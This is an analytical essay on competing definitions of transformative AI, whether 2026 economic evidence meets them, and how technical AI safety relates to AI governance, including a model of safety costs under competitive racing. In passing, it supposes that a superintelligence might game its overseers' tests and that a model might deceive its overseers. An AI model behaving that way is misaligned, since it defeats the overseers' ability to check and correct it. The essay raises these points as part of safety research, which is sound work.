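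A technology can reach this point because people come to depend on it, as they do on electricity. It can also change incentives permanently. Governments could dismantle every nuclear warhead, but people would still know how to build them, and any state planning a war would have to allow for that. A more trivial case of lock-in, also from the paper, is the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and is still the standard layout even though many people now think it a poor one.

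The keyboard example shows why irreversibility alone is a weak test. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add two dimensions, breadth and extremity. Breadth is how many aspects of life and society a change affects. Extremity is how large the change is relative to the period in which it happens. They use these to define three levels.

"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" calls AI narrowly transformative if it could cause practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. It gives the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare as a historical analogue. It also suggests that wider use of then-existing AI might be enough, for instance through mass surveillance or swarms of armed drones.

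AI is called "transformative", without a qualifying adverb, if it could cause irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are comparable technologies. A key sign of such change would be a rise in productivity across the whole economy. Suggested routes to it are language models and systems that learn to make decisions from large stores of recorded data.

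Radically transformative AI must meet the same standard of breadth and also have potentially extreme effects, either radical changes in the measures of human progress and well-being or the reversal of trends that had seemed practically irreversible, such as the entrenched inequalities left by colonialism. This level corresponds to the agricultural and industrial revolutions rather than to any single technology. The authors think systems that could collectively do most economically relevant tasks might reach it, whether as one human-level intelligence or as many separate services.

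"Radically" here is much stricter than "radical" in Dafoe's definition. Nuclear weapons brought a radical change in power, which is enough for Dafoe, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use them as the standard example of the lowest level. Even electricity does not count as "radically transformative". A reader who moves between the two works could easily mistake a claim about a new kind of weapon for one about a new industrial revolution.

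The three levels are probably the most useful refinement of the term, because they let people specify how large a change they mean. The requirement of irreversibility is more doubtful. If AI caused the Depression-scale crisis that Dafoe described, and economies recovered after ten years, the change might not count as transformative at any of the three levels, although most people who lived through it would disagree. The definition also excludes racial and gender bias in AI systems, on the grounds that a century of progress shows such problems to be reversible to a significant degree. That progress took generations, so the exclusion will seem hasty to many readers.

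Another weakness is that the levels combine breadth and extremity. For practical reasons, the paper treats the two as rising together, but a technology that mainly affects one domain can have extreme effects everywhere if things go badly. The paper acknowledges that autonomous weapons, which it classes as narrow, might lead to an unprecedented war between great powers.

They also ask whether radically transformative AI would usually come after weaker forms or could arrive first, but they leave the question open. Steam power and the domestication of plants began as single important technologies and led to radical change, whereas nuclear weapons had a narrow effect and led to nothing broader, at least directly. If weaker forms of AI usually came first, governments would have time to learn from them, but if radically transformative AI could arrive first, governments would need to prepare without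 that experience.

The definition in Horowitz (2018), a paper on AI and the balance of power, is below even their lowest level. It covers AI that can go beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence". This definition depends only on ability and has an upper limit. Read literally, it excludes superintelligence, which would be the clearest example of transformative AI for Karnofsky and Dafoe.

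### The definitions side by side

The table lists the definitions roughly from strict to loose. "Checked in advance" means that someone could tell whether a system qualifies before it has affected society.

| Author | What is measured | Threshold | Is one domain enough? | Can it be checked in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Ability | Better than humans at every economically valuable task | No | Partly, by testing |
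| Karnofsky, general version | Effect on society | Agricultural or industrial revolution | Yes, if the effect is large enough | No |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Possible long-term effect | Industrial revolution | Yes, if the effect is large enough | Only by judging potential |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radically transformative | Potential effect | Irreversible, broad and extreme change | No | Only by judging potential |
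| Karnofsky, jobs criterion | Ability and cost | Most full-time jobs of 2016, or over half of world wages | No | Largely, by testing |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Growth in total factor productivity | At least 3 to 5 times the historical average | Only if it moves the whole economy | No, but statistics can settle it later |
| Trammell and Korinek | Growth and labour's share of income | A break in either long-run pattern | Only if it moves the whole economy | No, but statistics can settle it later |
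| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, transformative | Potential effect | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | No | Only by judging potential |
| Dafoe | Potential effect | Radical change in welfare, wealth or power | Yes | Only by judging potential |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrowly transformative | Potential effect | Irreversible change in one domain | Yes | Only by judging potential |
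| Horowitz | Ability | More than a narrow task, less than superintelligence | No | Yes |

### Effects or abilities?

The entry on transformative AI at LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, defines the term in the usual way, by effects, and defines AGI and superintelligence by abilities. But as the table shows, several authors have used "transformative AI" for a level of ability, and the same people sometimes switch between the two meanings.

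Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal have used three different thresholds, based on growth, ability and historical scale. Their agenda uses the productivity test. For their conference at Stanford in September 2025, Agrawal and colleagues asked participants to assume something like the "country of geniuses in a data center" described by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. This meant millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. According to Forbes (2026), the statement that the three economists helped to organise in 2026 warns of an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

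A conference on economic effects has good reason to define transformative AI by ability. If researchers define it as AI that at least triples productivity growth, they cannot usefully ask whether it will raise productivity growth. A definition based on ability leaves the effects open, and the conference papers reached different conclusions about them. Benjamin Jones, for instance, found that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. A definition based on effects is more useful earlier, when researchers are deciding what to study. Under that definition, they would include a surveillance system or a tool for designing weapons if its consequences could be large enough, however little it resembles a human mind.

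Abilities have a clear advantage over effects for forecasting, because a test can show whether a system has them. Effects also depend on prices, laws and how quickly organisations change, so forecasts of them can go wrong in more ways. People may also have no agreed way to decide whether such a forecast came true. Karnofsky's criterion for scientific AI, for example, depends on which technology people "ultimately" credit with a historic transition, and they might not agree for a century.

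Forecasters have used what AI can do as a stand-in for its effect on society. When Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, the survey he found most useful had asked about high-level machine intelligence. Respondents' dates for a 10% chance of it had a median of 2024 and a mean of 2034. He regarded high-level machine intelligence as mostly the stricter concept, so transformative AI should, if anything, come sooner. He still gave the survey limited weight because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. The inference also works only if ability leads to impact fairly quickly, since a correct date for the ability would be a poor guide to when society changed if adoption took thirty years.

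The difference matters most for policy. If a government requires special precautions for transformative AI and defines it by productivity growth, the rule will take effect only after the change is under way, perhaps years after, given the J-curve. A rule based on tested abilities can apply before release, but one that applied only to AGI would miss a specialised system that was very good at breaking into computer networks and poor at everything else. The practical answer is to choose which abilities to test for based on their possible effects, and then write the rule in terms of those abilities.

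Karnofsky's general definition, which covers AI that "precipitates" a transition, also has a problem when applied to policy. Suppose AI makes a new class of autonomous weapon possible, and governments agree on a ban that holds. No transition takes place, so on a literal reading the AI was never transformative, even though governments agreed to the ban because of the danger. Dafoe's "could lead to" and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "potential" are harder for forecasters to check, but they can still cover AI when good governance prevents the transition.

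## Is AI already transformative by these definitions?

By late 2026, AI clearly met the loosest of these definitions and clearly did not meet the strictest. For those in between, the answer depends largely on whether they are based on what AI has already changed or what it could change. Most of the evidence on what it has changed comes from the United States, which has many of the leading developers and detailed statistics, and the effects may differ in other countries.

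### Wealth

The productivity test from Brynjolfsson and colleagues is the easiest to compare with data. If total factor productivity has historically grown by an average of 1% a year, AI would have to raise that growth to at least 3% to pass the test. Labour productivity (output per hour worked) is a related measure that is published sooner. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026.

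A single quarter is a poor guide, even if its figure seems to pass the test. The Bureau had just raised its estimate for the previous quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, and the third-quarter figure is also preliminary. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter.

Even 2.1% probably overstates the growth of total factor productivity, because output per hour also rises when firms give each worker more equipment. Rearranging the formula for total factor productivity gives:

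growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

Capital per hour is almost certainly rising during a boom in data centres, so total factor productivity must be growing by less than 2.1%, well short of 3%. An economist who took 0.5% as the historical average would set the threshold at only 1.5%, which these figures could not rule out, but would still have to show that AI caused that growth.

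The evidence on what is driving productivity growth gives little support to the view that AI has already passed the test. US labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, based mostly on analysis done in June 2026, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recent pickup probably reflects factors older than generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, because it is spreading widely, prompting related inventions and continuing to improve.

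So far AI has affected spending more than productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. The associated rise in share prices, which makes households richer and readier to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman believes a small gain in productivity has begun, but he calls the signs of it debatable. He also warns that the model works much the same in reverse, so most of the extra output would disappear if the boom ended and the stock gains were lost.

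AI adoption is widespread but shallow. Carollo and colleagues report rapid growth in the use of AI by consumers and firms, although most firms use it lightly or not at all. Developers' revenue is large by ordinary standards but small relative to the investment. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* reports a discussion in which the economist Jared Bernstein put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and thought it would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its spending. That is roughly seven to ten times its current revenue. Revenue is only a rough guide to AI's economic value, however, because customers may gain much more or much less from a product than they pay for it.

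In a paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb suggest one reason why capable AI systems might add little at first. They say managers have designed most workflows so that nobody needs to solve unusual problems. A sudden supply of genius-level AI would therefore have little to do until firms reorganise.

The division of income has changed more noticeably. Labour's share of output in US nonfarm businesses fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, real hourly pay rose by 1.0%, about half as fast as output per hour. A break in the long-run pattern of labour's share would meet Trammell and Korinek's definition. But Dafoe wrote about pressure on labour's share in 2018, years before firms could adopt generative AI. Because the record low continues an older decline, it is weak evidence of a break and even weaker evidence that AI caused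 one.

### Welfare

There was no sign of mass unemployment in late 2026. US employers added 165,000 jobs in October and the unemployment rate fell to 4.1%, according to official figures quoted in PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026). These totals could hide serious harm to particular groups. They also include the effects of the data-centre and stock market booms, which Furman estimates have together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. AI may therefore be creating jobs through spending while removing others through automation.

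Researchers disagree most about young workers. Carollo and colleagues see evidence of some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but they describe the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed. Studies of starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI also conflict. AI's effect is hard to isolate, partly because firms can stop hiring much more easily than they can dismiss people, so anything that makes employers cautious, including high interest rates, will hurt new graduates first. To attribute the harm to AI, a researcher has to show that young people did worse in exposed jobs than in similar jobs that AI barely affects, and that nothing else explains the gap.

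People also differ in how well they would cope with losing a job. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Manning and Aguirre, who found that many highly exposed American workers are well placed to adapt, but that 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, have little capacity to do so. This figure measures vulnerability, not jobs already lost. Furman is particularly worried about the next recession. In the discussion with Bernstein, he said he feared that companies would not rehire the workers they had replaced with AI.

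The effects on health will take longer to show up. A drug that AI helps to discover in 2026 must still go through years of clinical trials before it can lengthen many lives. Carollo and colleagues cite AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a case of AI speeding up research, but faster research is only an early step towards better health.

Some everyday benefits of AI, such as a chatbot's help with understanding a diagnosis or a child's homework, may already be substantial, although GDP largely excludes them. These benefits do not demonstrate a radical change in welfare, but the usual statistics would be slow to detect one.

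### Power

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* noted that a government with enough money could run widespread surveillance even with the far less capable AI of its day. AI's potential to radically change power is therefore hard to deny, though this doesn't mean it has made any particular regime safe from its citizens.

AI could also make computer networks easier to attack. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that advanced AI will be widely available, including to people who want to misuse it, so they want stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. If only one government has an offensive tool, it gains an advantage over its rivals, but if criminals and small states have it too, every government becomes more vulnerable.

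On persuasion, Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet in which AI damages the supply of reliable information. When AI passes on whatever anyone discovers, people have less reason to pay to find things out. False claims also become cheaper to produce and harder to detect. This result is theoretical, and a change in who holds power would be difficult to confirm even if it happened. A chatbot might change many people's minds in an experiment, but voters hear from many sources before an election, and nobody can rerun the election without the chatbot to compare the results.

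States' dependence on a few firms is easier to see. Carollo and colleagues write that in the United States, a handful of companies dominate the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Customers can instead use open models, which anyone can download and run, and many of which come from China. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI used an open model, although other data show the use of open models growing quickly among heavy users.

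A country with no leading developer of its own has to buy from these companies or use open models. A supplier's power over its customers depends on how easily they can leave, which market share alone doesn't show. A ministry that could switch to an open model within a few weeks would have little to fear from being cut off, but one whose tax system or air defences would stop working might concede a lot to keep the service.

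### Two readings of the same evidence

People who expect radical change soon often point to the pace of technical progress, especially AI's growing role in research. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help build a better one, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has predicted that US economic growth will rise from about 2% a year to 10–15%, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026).

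Some evidence supports this reading. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. If that continued for three years, the same computing power would accomplish 27 times as much. They also mention AI coding tools that speed up AI research, and the apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

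Narayanan and Kapoor hold the main opposing view. They describe AI as a "normal technology", by which they mean something like electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades because people had to rebuild factories, laws and habits around it. In their STABL statement, they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also say that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities will.

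Narayanan and Kapoor give medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, while sceptics reply that clinical trials take years no matter how fast laboratories discover drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the sceptics about the trials, but criticise both sides for ending the conversation there. They want to know whether regulators could safely speed up testing, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations. They also reject the view that existing institutions should stay as they are, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example of the harm this view causes.

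The two sides also differ about AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish tasks whose results a computer can check from open-ended ones, where judging the result takes expertise. They accept that AI has improved rapidly at the first kind but see a growing gap between its performance on the two. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading AI agents produced.

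This is probably the best evidence for their view, although it is an early result and they plan to repeat the tests with better models. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't contradict it, because other people, and sometimes software, can check a mathematical proof step by step. The claim that AI is about to automate AI research would be much stronger if agents could also decide which questions were worth asking and recognise a disappointing answer.

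Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would accelerate an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) get a similar result in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which models the US economy up to 2030. Even in their most extreme scenario, AI's contribution to new ideas raises labour productivity by well under 1%, because research still depends on physical tasks. They regard this as a likely lower bound, since their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. In another 2026 paper that Korinek co-wrote, such feedback can produce explosive growth.

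How much slow sectors hold back overall growth depends partly on their share of the economy. The article in The Korea Times argues that AI could greatly help manufacturing and professions such as law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies, but would do little for care work, construction or hospitality. Doubling productivity in that 20% would therefore raise total output by only 20%.

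The true gain might be smaller. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is not a good substitute for another. A hospital with unlimited free paperwork still needs nurses. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which they set at 0.5. In a simple version of their model with labour as the only input, doubling productivity in a share *s* of the economy multiplies total output per worker by:

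1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* × √½)²

With *s* at 0.2, the gain is about 13%. If the work in that fifth of the economy became free, the second term in the brackets would vanish, and output would rise by only about 56%.

A 13% gain could push growth above the economists' threshold if it arrived quickly. Over ten years it would add about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth. Added to 1% growth in total factor productivity, that gives 2.2%, which is below the threshold. Over five years it would add about 2.4 points, giving 3.4%, which is above the threshold for those five years. So how fast organisations adopt AI matters even if the sceptical article's figures are right.

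Firms might move faster with AI than factories did with electricity. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* points out that people can add AI to information technology they already use, so it could transform society in much less time. The paper adds that a fast change would leave firms less time to find new work for displaced employees. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that installing software was never the slow part. A law firm that buys an AI system in an afternoon still has to decide who is responsible for the advice.

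Most economists seem to expect something between the extremes. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, 54% expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all G20 members over the next ten years, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *金融時報調查*. The report says the economists as a group did not expect mass unemployment.

### What would favour each reading

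Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from an institute at Anthropic, set out three scenarios to compare assumptions, and attach no probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% (the Bureau's 53% uses a different measure). Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

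The scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so the muted figures of 2026 are as compatible with the start of a very large effect as with a small one. A weak productivity report in early 2027 should therefore not reassure someone who fears the extreme scenario. A record score on a capability test should not worry Narayanan and Kapoor either, because they already expect rapid progress of that kind.

Better evidence for the fast reading would be experts accepting AI agents' open-ended research as often as good human work, firms letting AI handle whole projects, or cognitive workers' wages starting to fall behind those of electricians and builders. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs end up 34% higher.

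The slower reading would gain support if AI kept improving for several years while most firms still used it lightly. A backlog of promising drugs awaiting trials would also support it, by showing that discovery was no longer the bottleneck. If trial reforms then cleared the backlog, progress would speed up, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still have been right about what had slowed it.

### The verdicts

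The productivity J-curve suggests that a test based on realised effects can show whether AI is transformative only after a delay. The measurements themselves also take years to finalise. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics was still revising its estimates for years as far back as 2021.

Tests of potential effects have the opposite weakness, because they are too easy to pass. Surveillance technology passed some years ago, and almost every powerful new system will pass too, so a government can learn very little from a pass about what to do or how soon to do it.

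Something between the two would be more useful. Korinek and colleagues' model uses the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, and how much they gain from each use. Researchers can measure all of these before the effects are large enough to see in GDP. Suppose, for illustration, that AI could help with 20% of work by cost, that people used it for a quarter of that work, and that it saved 30% each time. The saving for the whole economy would be 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 1.5%. If use rose to three quarters, the saving would triple, and researchers might see the change in surveys of firms well before it appeared in productivity figures.

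The verdicts below apply to AI as it stood in late 2026. "Undecidable" means that informed people could reasonably reach different verdicts from the same evidence.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Not met | Humans still do better at some valuable work, including open-ended research |
| Karnofsky, general version | Undecidable | No transition is visible yet, but one may have begun |
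| Zhang and Dafoe | Undecidable | Nobody can say how likely an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution is |
| *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, radical level | Undecidable | Same difficulty |
| Karnofsky, jobs criterion | Not met | Much paid work is physical, and AI still needs human help with a good deal of the rest |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Not met | Productivity growth is near its long-run average |
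| Trammell and Korinek | Undecidable | Growth is ordinary; labour's share is at a record low, for unclear reasons |
| *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, middle level | Met, on potential | AI has the marks of a general purpose technology |
| Dafoe | Met, on potential | AI could radically change power, at least through surveillance |
| *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, narrow level | Met, on potential | Surveillance could permanently change one domain |
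| Horowitz | Met | Current systems do many kinds of task and are not superintelligent |

The verdict on Karnofsky's general definition could change in hindsight, if historians come to date a great transition from before 2026.

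## Why treat technical AI safety and AI governance as separate fields?

In a footnote to the agenda's chapter on AI safety, Dafoe says that safety and governance can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for the work needed to build beneficial AI, meaning that each piece of work belongs to exactly one of them.

He makes only the modest claim that people can use the words this way. The categories are easily made exhaustive if governance covers everything that isn't technical, and the agenda comes close to that, with topics that include forecasting, inequality, public opinion, nuclear strategy and moral values. The drawback is that governance becomes a very mixed field. For example, a researcher who models wages may have little in common with one who designs an arms treaty, except that neither is building an AI system.

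Technical AI safety and AI governance are hard to keep separate as categories. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, for example, covers technical analysis and tools that support governance, which could be classed as technical safety by method or as governance by purpose.

Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. *AI safety* (2020), by Juric, Sandic and Brcic, divides the subject of making AI safe for humans into technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy, which makes policy a branch of safety. The 2018 agenda does nearly the reverse by including a chapter on safety in a document about governance. Either arrangement works, but readers need to know which one a writer is using. A company that says it spends 5% of its budget on AI safety might be counting only its engineers or also its policy staff.

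People can also mean quite different things when they call the fields separate:

- **Separate concepts.** The fields ask different questions. How to make a system pursue a given goal is a different question from who should choose the goal.
- **Separate research communities.** Different people work on the questions, with their own training, journals, conferences and funders.
- **Separate responsibility for outcomes.** Each group answers only for its own part. Safety researchers would answer for whether a system behaves as intended, and governance researchers and policymakers for whether anyone should have released it.

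Technical AI safety and AI governance could be separate in their concepts, their research communities or their responsibilities, and one kind of separation doesn't imply another. The same person can work on two distinct questions, and two communities can share responsibility for one result. The footnote says the concepts are separate, and by calling safety a "distinct, specialized field", it suggests that the communities are too. It doesn't support the idea that their responsibilities are separate. In his 2020 essay, Dafoe called it imperative that the fields be "in conversation with each other", and said he wanted a "Metropolis" with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking rather than an isolated "Island".

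His later career fits this reading. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he described the "frontier safety and governance" team he had gone on to direct at Google DeepMind. The team tests models for dangerous capabilities, advises on norms and regulation, and plans for the approach of AGI. It works with separate teams for technical safety, alignment and policy. The company therefore keeps its specialists in separate teams while giving one group both technical and governance work. One example doesn't show that this arrangement is best, but it does show that specialisation and shared responsibility are compatible.

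### The arguments for separation

One reason to have two communities is that the work requires different skills and produces different kinds of evidence. Safety researchers can often train a system, change one thing and train it again. Governance researchers can't run a similar experiment to find out whether rival powers would honour an AI treaty. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that it is hard to experiment on the future or be quantitative about it, so the subject doesn't fit the methods some branches of political science prefer. He suggested using historical cases, economic models, forecasting and moral philosophy instead. Experts in neural networks and historians of nuclear diplomacy would be poorly placed to judge each other's work.

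The publication record shows a divide of this kind. Juric and colleagues searched for papers published between 1985 and 2019 and listed the five journals with the most papers on technical safety and the five with the most on AI ethics. No journal appeared on both lists. *Expert Systems with Applications* led the technical list with 249 papers, while the top two ethics journals had 32 each. AI policy had too few papers to be worth ranking, and almost none before 2018.

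These counts are only rough evidence about safety and governance, because ethics is not the same as governance and the technical searches covered broad topics such as privacy and explaining a model's decisions. Much of the relevant work also appeared on blogs or as preprints, outside the journals. Still, a separate governance community formed. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, describes a young, interdisciplinary field with its own research agendas and syllabi.

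The difference in evidence between the two fields is largest for systems that already exist. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, and one might also game its overseers' tests, so both fields have to rely heavily on argument when studying the most extreme risks.

Separation also lets people make progress on part of a problem without waiting for the rest. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe advised newcomers to look for "modular" projects, such as a case study of an earlier attempt to control a dangerous technology. On the technical side, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, setting aside the sociotechnical side of safety (the people and organisations around a system) to keep the analysis focused. They think a complete defence should include sociotechnical approaches, but they didn't need to study those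 approaches to compare the techniques.

Even so, they could not leave institutions out entirely. They list seven conditions under which alignment techniques may fail, and one is that developers are unwilling or unable to pay for them. They take developers' willingness to pay as given and ask which techniques would be too expensive. Other researchers can then ask how to change what developers are willing to pay. This is a sensible way to divide the problem, provided that somebody works on the second question.

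Modular work risks leading researchers to choose problems because they are easy to isolate. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that social scientists should look for their keys where they think they dropped them, not where the lamplight is. The warning applies equally to safety researchers who prefer problems with convenient benchmarks.

Another argument for separating the fields is that solving alignment would leave other catastrophic risks in place. Even if researchers found a complete and inexpensive solution, three of the four risks in the 2018 agenda would remain: robust totalitarianism, great-power war and value erosion. A dictator's secret police, for example, could use a perfectly aligned surveillance system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) has a similar list, with misuse by rogue actors in place of value erosion, and three of its four risks would also remain.

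Dafoe supplies the premises of this argument, but using them to defend separate fields is an inference from his list. He comes closest to making the argument himself in the 2020 essay, where he contrasts accidents and misuse with structural risks. Someone could have prevented an accident or misuse by being more careful, more skilled or better motivated, but with structural risks it is hard to find any such person. For example, AI might shift the military balance so quickly that two nuclear powers stumble into war before they have adapted, even though every system worked as its designers intended. Researchers looking only for faults in those systems would find none to fix.

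This is probably the best argument for treating governance as a separate field, but it is weaker than it seems. Alignment is only part of technical safety, and Dafoe includes reducing misuse and "emergent risks" among the goals of safety research. Better technical tools for checking what a rival is doing could also make war less likely. Solving all of technical safety would therefore leave fewer problems than solving alignment alone. The argument also doesn't require different people to do the work. Barnett and Scher belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the 2018 agenda listed among the organisations working on technical safety.

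Another argument for separating the fields is credibility. This argument applies to scientific advice in general and does not come from Dafoe. If a researcher who is leading a campaign to ban deceptive models finds that a model deceives its overseers, her opponents can say that she found what she was looking for. Governments might trust her result more if she left the campaign to others.

However, researchers who stay out of politics can still have a stake in the results. Several of the organisations that the agenda listed in 2018 as doing safety work, including DeepMind and OpenAI, were also developing advanced AI. If a company's own staff report that its product is safe, outsiders have reason to doubt them, whether or not the staff take part in policy debates. Independence from the developer seems at least as important as distance from advocacy. The roles can also be separated without separating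 the fields. One person could test the model and another could draft the rule, but both would need to understand the test.

Keeping experts away from policy would also waste much of their credibility. In 2020, Dafoe counted credibility, authority and connections among the most useful things experts can gain from research, because these help them influence decisions.

### What the fields need to tell each other

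If different people do the two kinds of work, they need a way to exchange results. Dafoe suggests one when he asks about the "safety production function". In economics, a production function relates inputs such as labour and machines to the amount a firm produces. His version relates inputs to how safe an AI system is:

safety = *f*(computing power, money, talent, evaluation time, limits on the system, norms and institutions for reporting risks)

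Limits on an AI system might cover what it can act on, how fast it runs, or how general or capable it is. Norms and institutions can also make a laboratory safer, for example by letting engineers report a fault without fear of losing their jobs. Governance can therefore affect safety directly, as well as by persuading developers to spend more on it.

Safety researchers would try to estimate the function, and governance researchers would use the estimate to decide what to change. For instance, if safety depends mostly on evaluation time, governments should look for ways to give developers more time before release. If it depends mostly on talent, training more researchers may do more good. Governance research would also help safety researchers choose projects, because a safety technique that takes two years is of little use to a developer that expects a rival to overtake it in six months.

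Nobody knew the function in 2018, so Dafoe described the range of opinion about how much money and time reliable safety would take compared with developing the system. The table applies his ranges to a system that costs $1 billion and takes 12 months to develop.

| Difficulty | Cost of safety as a share of development | In money | In time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% | $10 million to $100 million | 4 days to 5 weeks |
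| Medium | 10–100% | $100 million to $1 billion | 5 weeks to 12 months |
| Hard or near impossible | Over 100% | Over $1 billion | Over 12 months |

He compares the hardest case to building a spacecraft for a moon landing without ever doing a test launch. He also lists "we don't know" as a separate view.

People who agree that making AI safe is moderately difficult can still disagree about what will happen. Dafoe describes optimists who think companies already have good reasons to invest in safety, just as builders don't want their bridges to fall down. Others expect a few accidents to bring lawsuits and regulation that correct the incentives, which works only if a recoverable accident comes before an unrecoverable one. Some think that incentives will stay imperfect but that humanity will muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. Pessimists expect the pursuit of profit and power, along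 with overconfidence, to outweigh safety. Because these disagreements aren't about engineering, a safety researcher who reports that the problem is of "medium" difficulty has told a government much less than it needs to know.

### A six-month lead

Suppose the developer of this $1 billion system is six months ahead of its only rival, which will do no safety work. Suppose too that safety work can't begin until the system exists. If safety costs a share *c* of development in both money and time, the delay is 12*c* months, and the developer's remaining lead is:

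6 − 12*c* months

If safety work adds 10% to the budget and schedule, the developer spends $100 million on it and still releases its system 4.8 months before the rival. At 40%, it spends $400 million and keeps a lead of 1.2 months. At 50%, the lead disappears. At 80%, the safety work takes 9.6 months, and the rival releases an unsafe system 3.6 months before the safe one is ready.

So this developer can do the safety work alone and still release first if the work adds less than 50% to development time and it can raise the money. Above 50%, it needs an agreement or a law that also binds the rival. If the work added 80% and both companies did it, both would release 9.6 months later, and the first would still be six months ahead. But the rival would gain by cheating, because it would then release 3.6 months ahead instead of six months behind. The agreement would therefore need verification,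 meaning that an outsider checks that each company keeps its promise.

The 50% threshold depends on the assumptions. In general, it is:

lead ÷ (development time × share of safety work that must wait until the system exists)

If half of the safety work could run alongside development, the developer could accept safety work that took up to as long as development itself. If development took 24 months and all the safety work had to wait until afterward, the limit would fall to 25% of development time. This is why Dafoe asks whether developers need to do safety work early or late. The technical answer could determine whether companies need a treaty.

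A developer that has the money and time for safety work may still have a selfish reason to skip it. Suppose that safety costs 40%, which here means $400 million and 4.8 months of lead, and that each month of lead is worth $50 million in profit. The total cost is then $640 million. Suppose also that the work would prevent a 10% chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $1 billion. The work would reduce expected losses by $10 billion for society as a whole but by only $100 million for the company, so the company would be better off skipping it. A law that made the company liable for a tenth of the damage would raise its expected loss to $1 billion and change its decision, as long as it could pay.

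If a slightly better system wins the whole market, a developer loses a lot by giving up even a month of its lead. Dafoe expects governance to be manageable if making systems safe reduces their performance only a little and small gains in performance bring little extra profit or power. If the reverse is true, he thinks the world may need much more radical institutional changes.

### Cheap techniques may fail together

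A single percentage leaves out some of what governments would need to know. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for the disadvantages of making a system safe, and they say the main one is often worse performance. Unlike a delay, worse performance still leaves the system less capable than its rivals after release.

More spending may also fail to improve safety. Developers increasingly rely on several layers of protection, in the hope that one will work if another fails. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is still 10%, so nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

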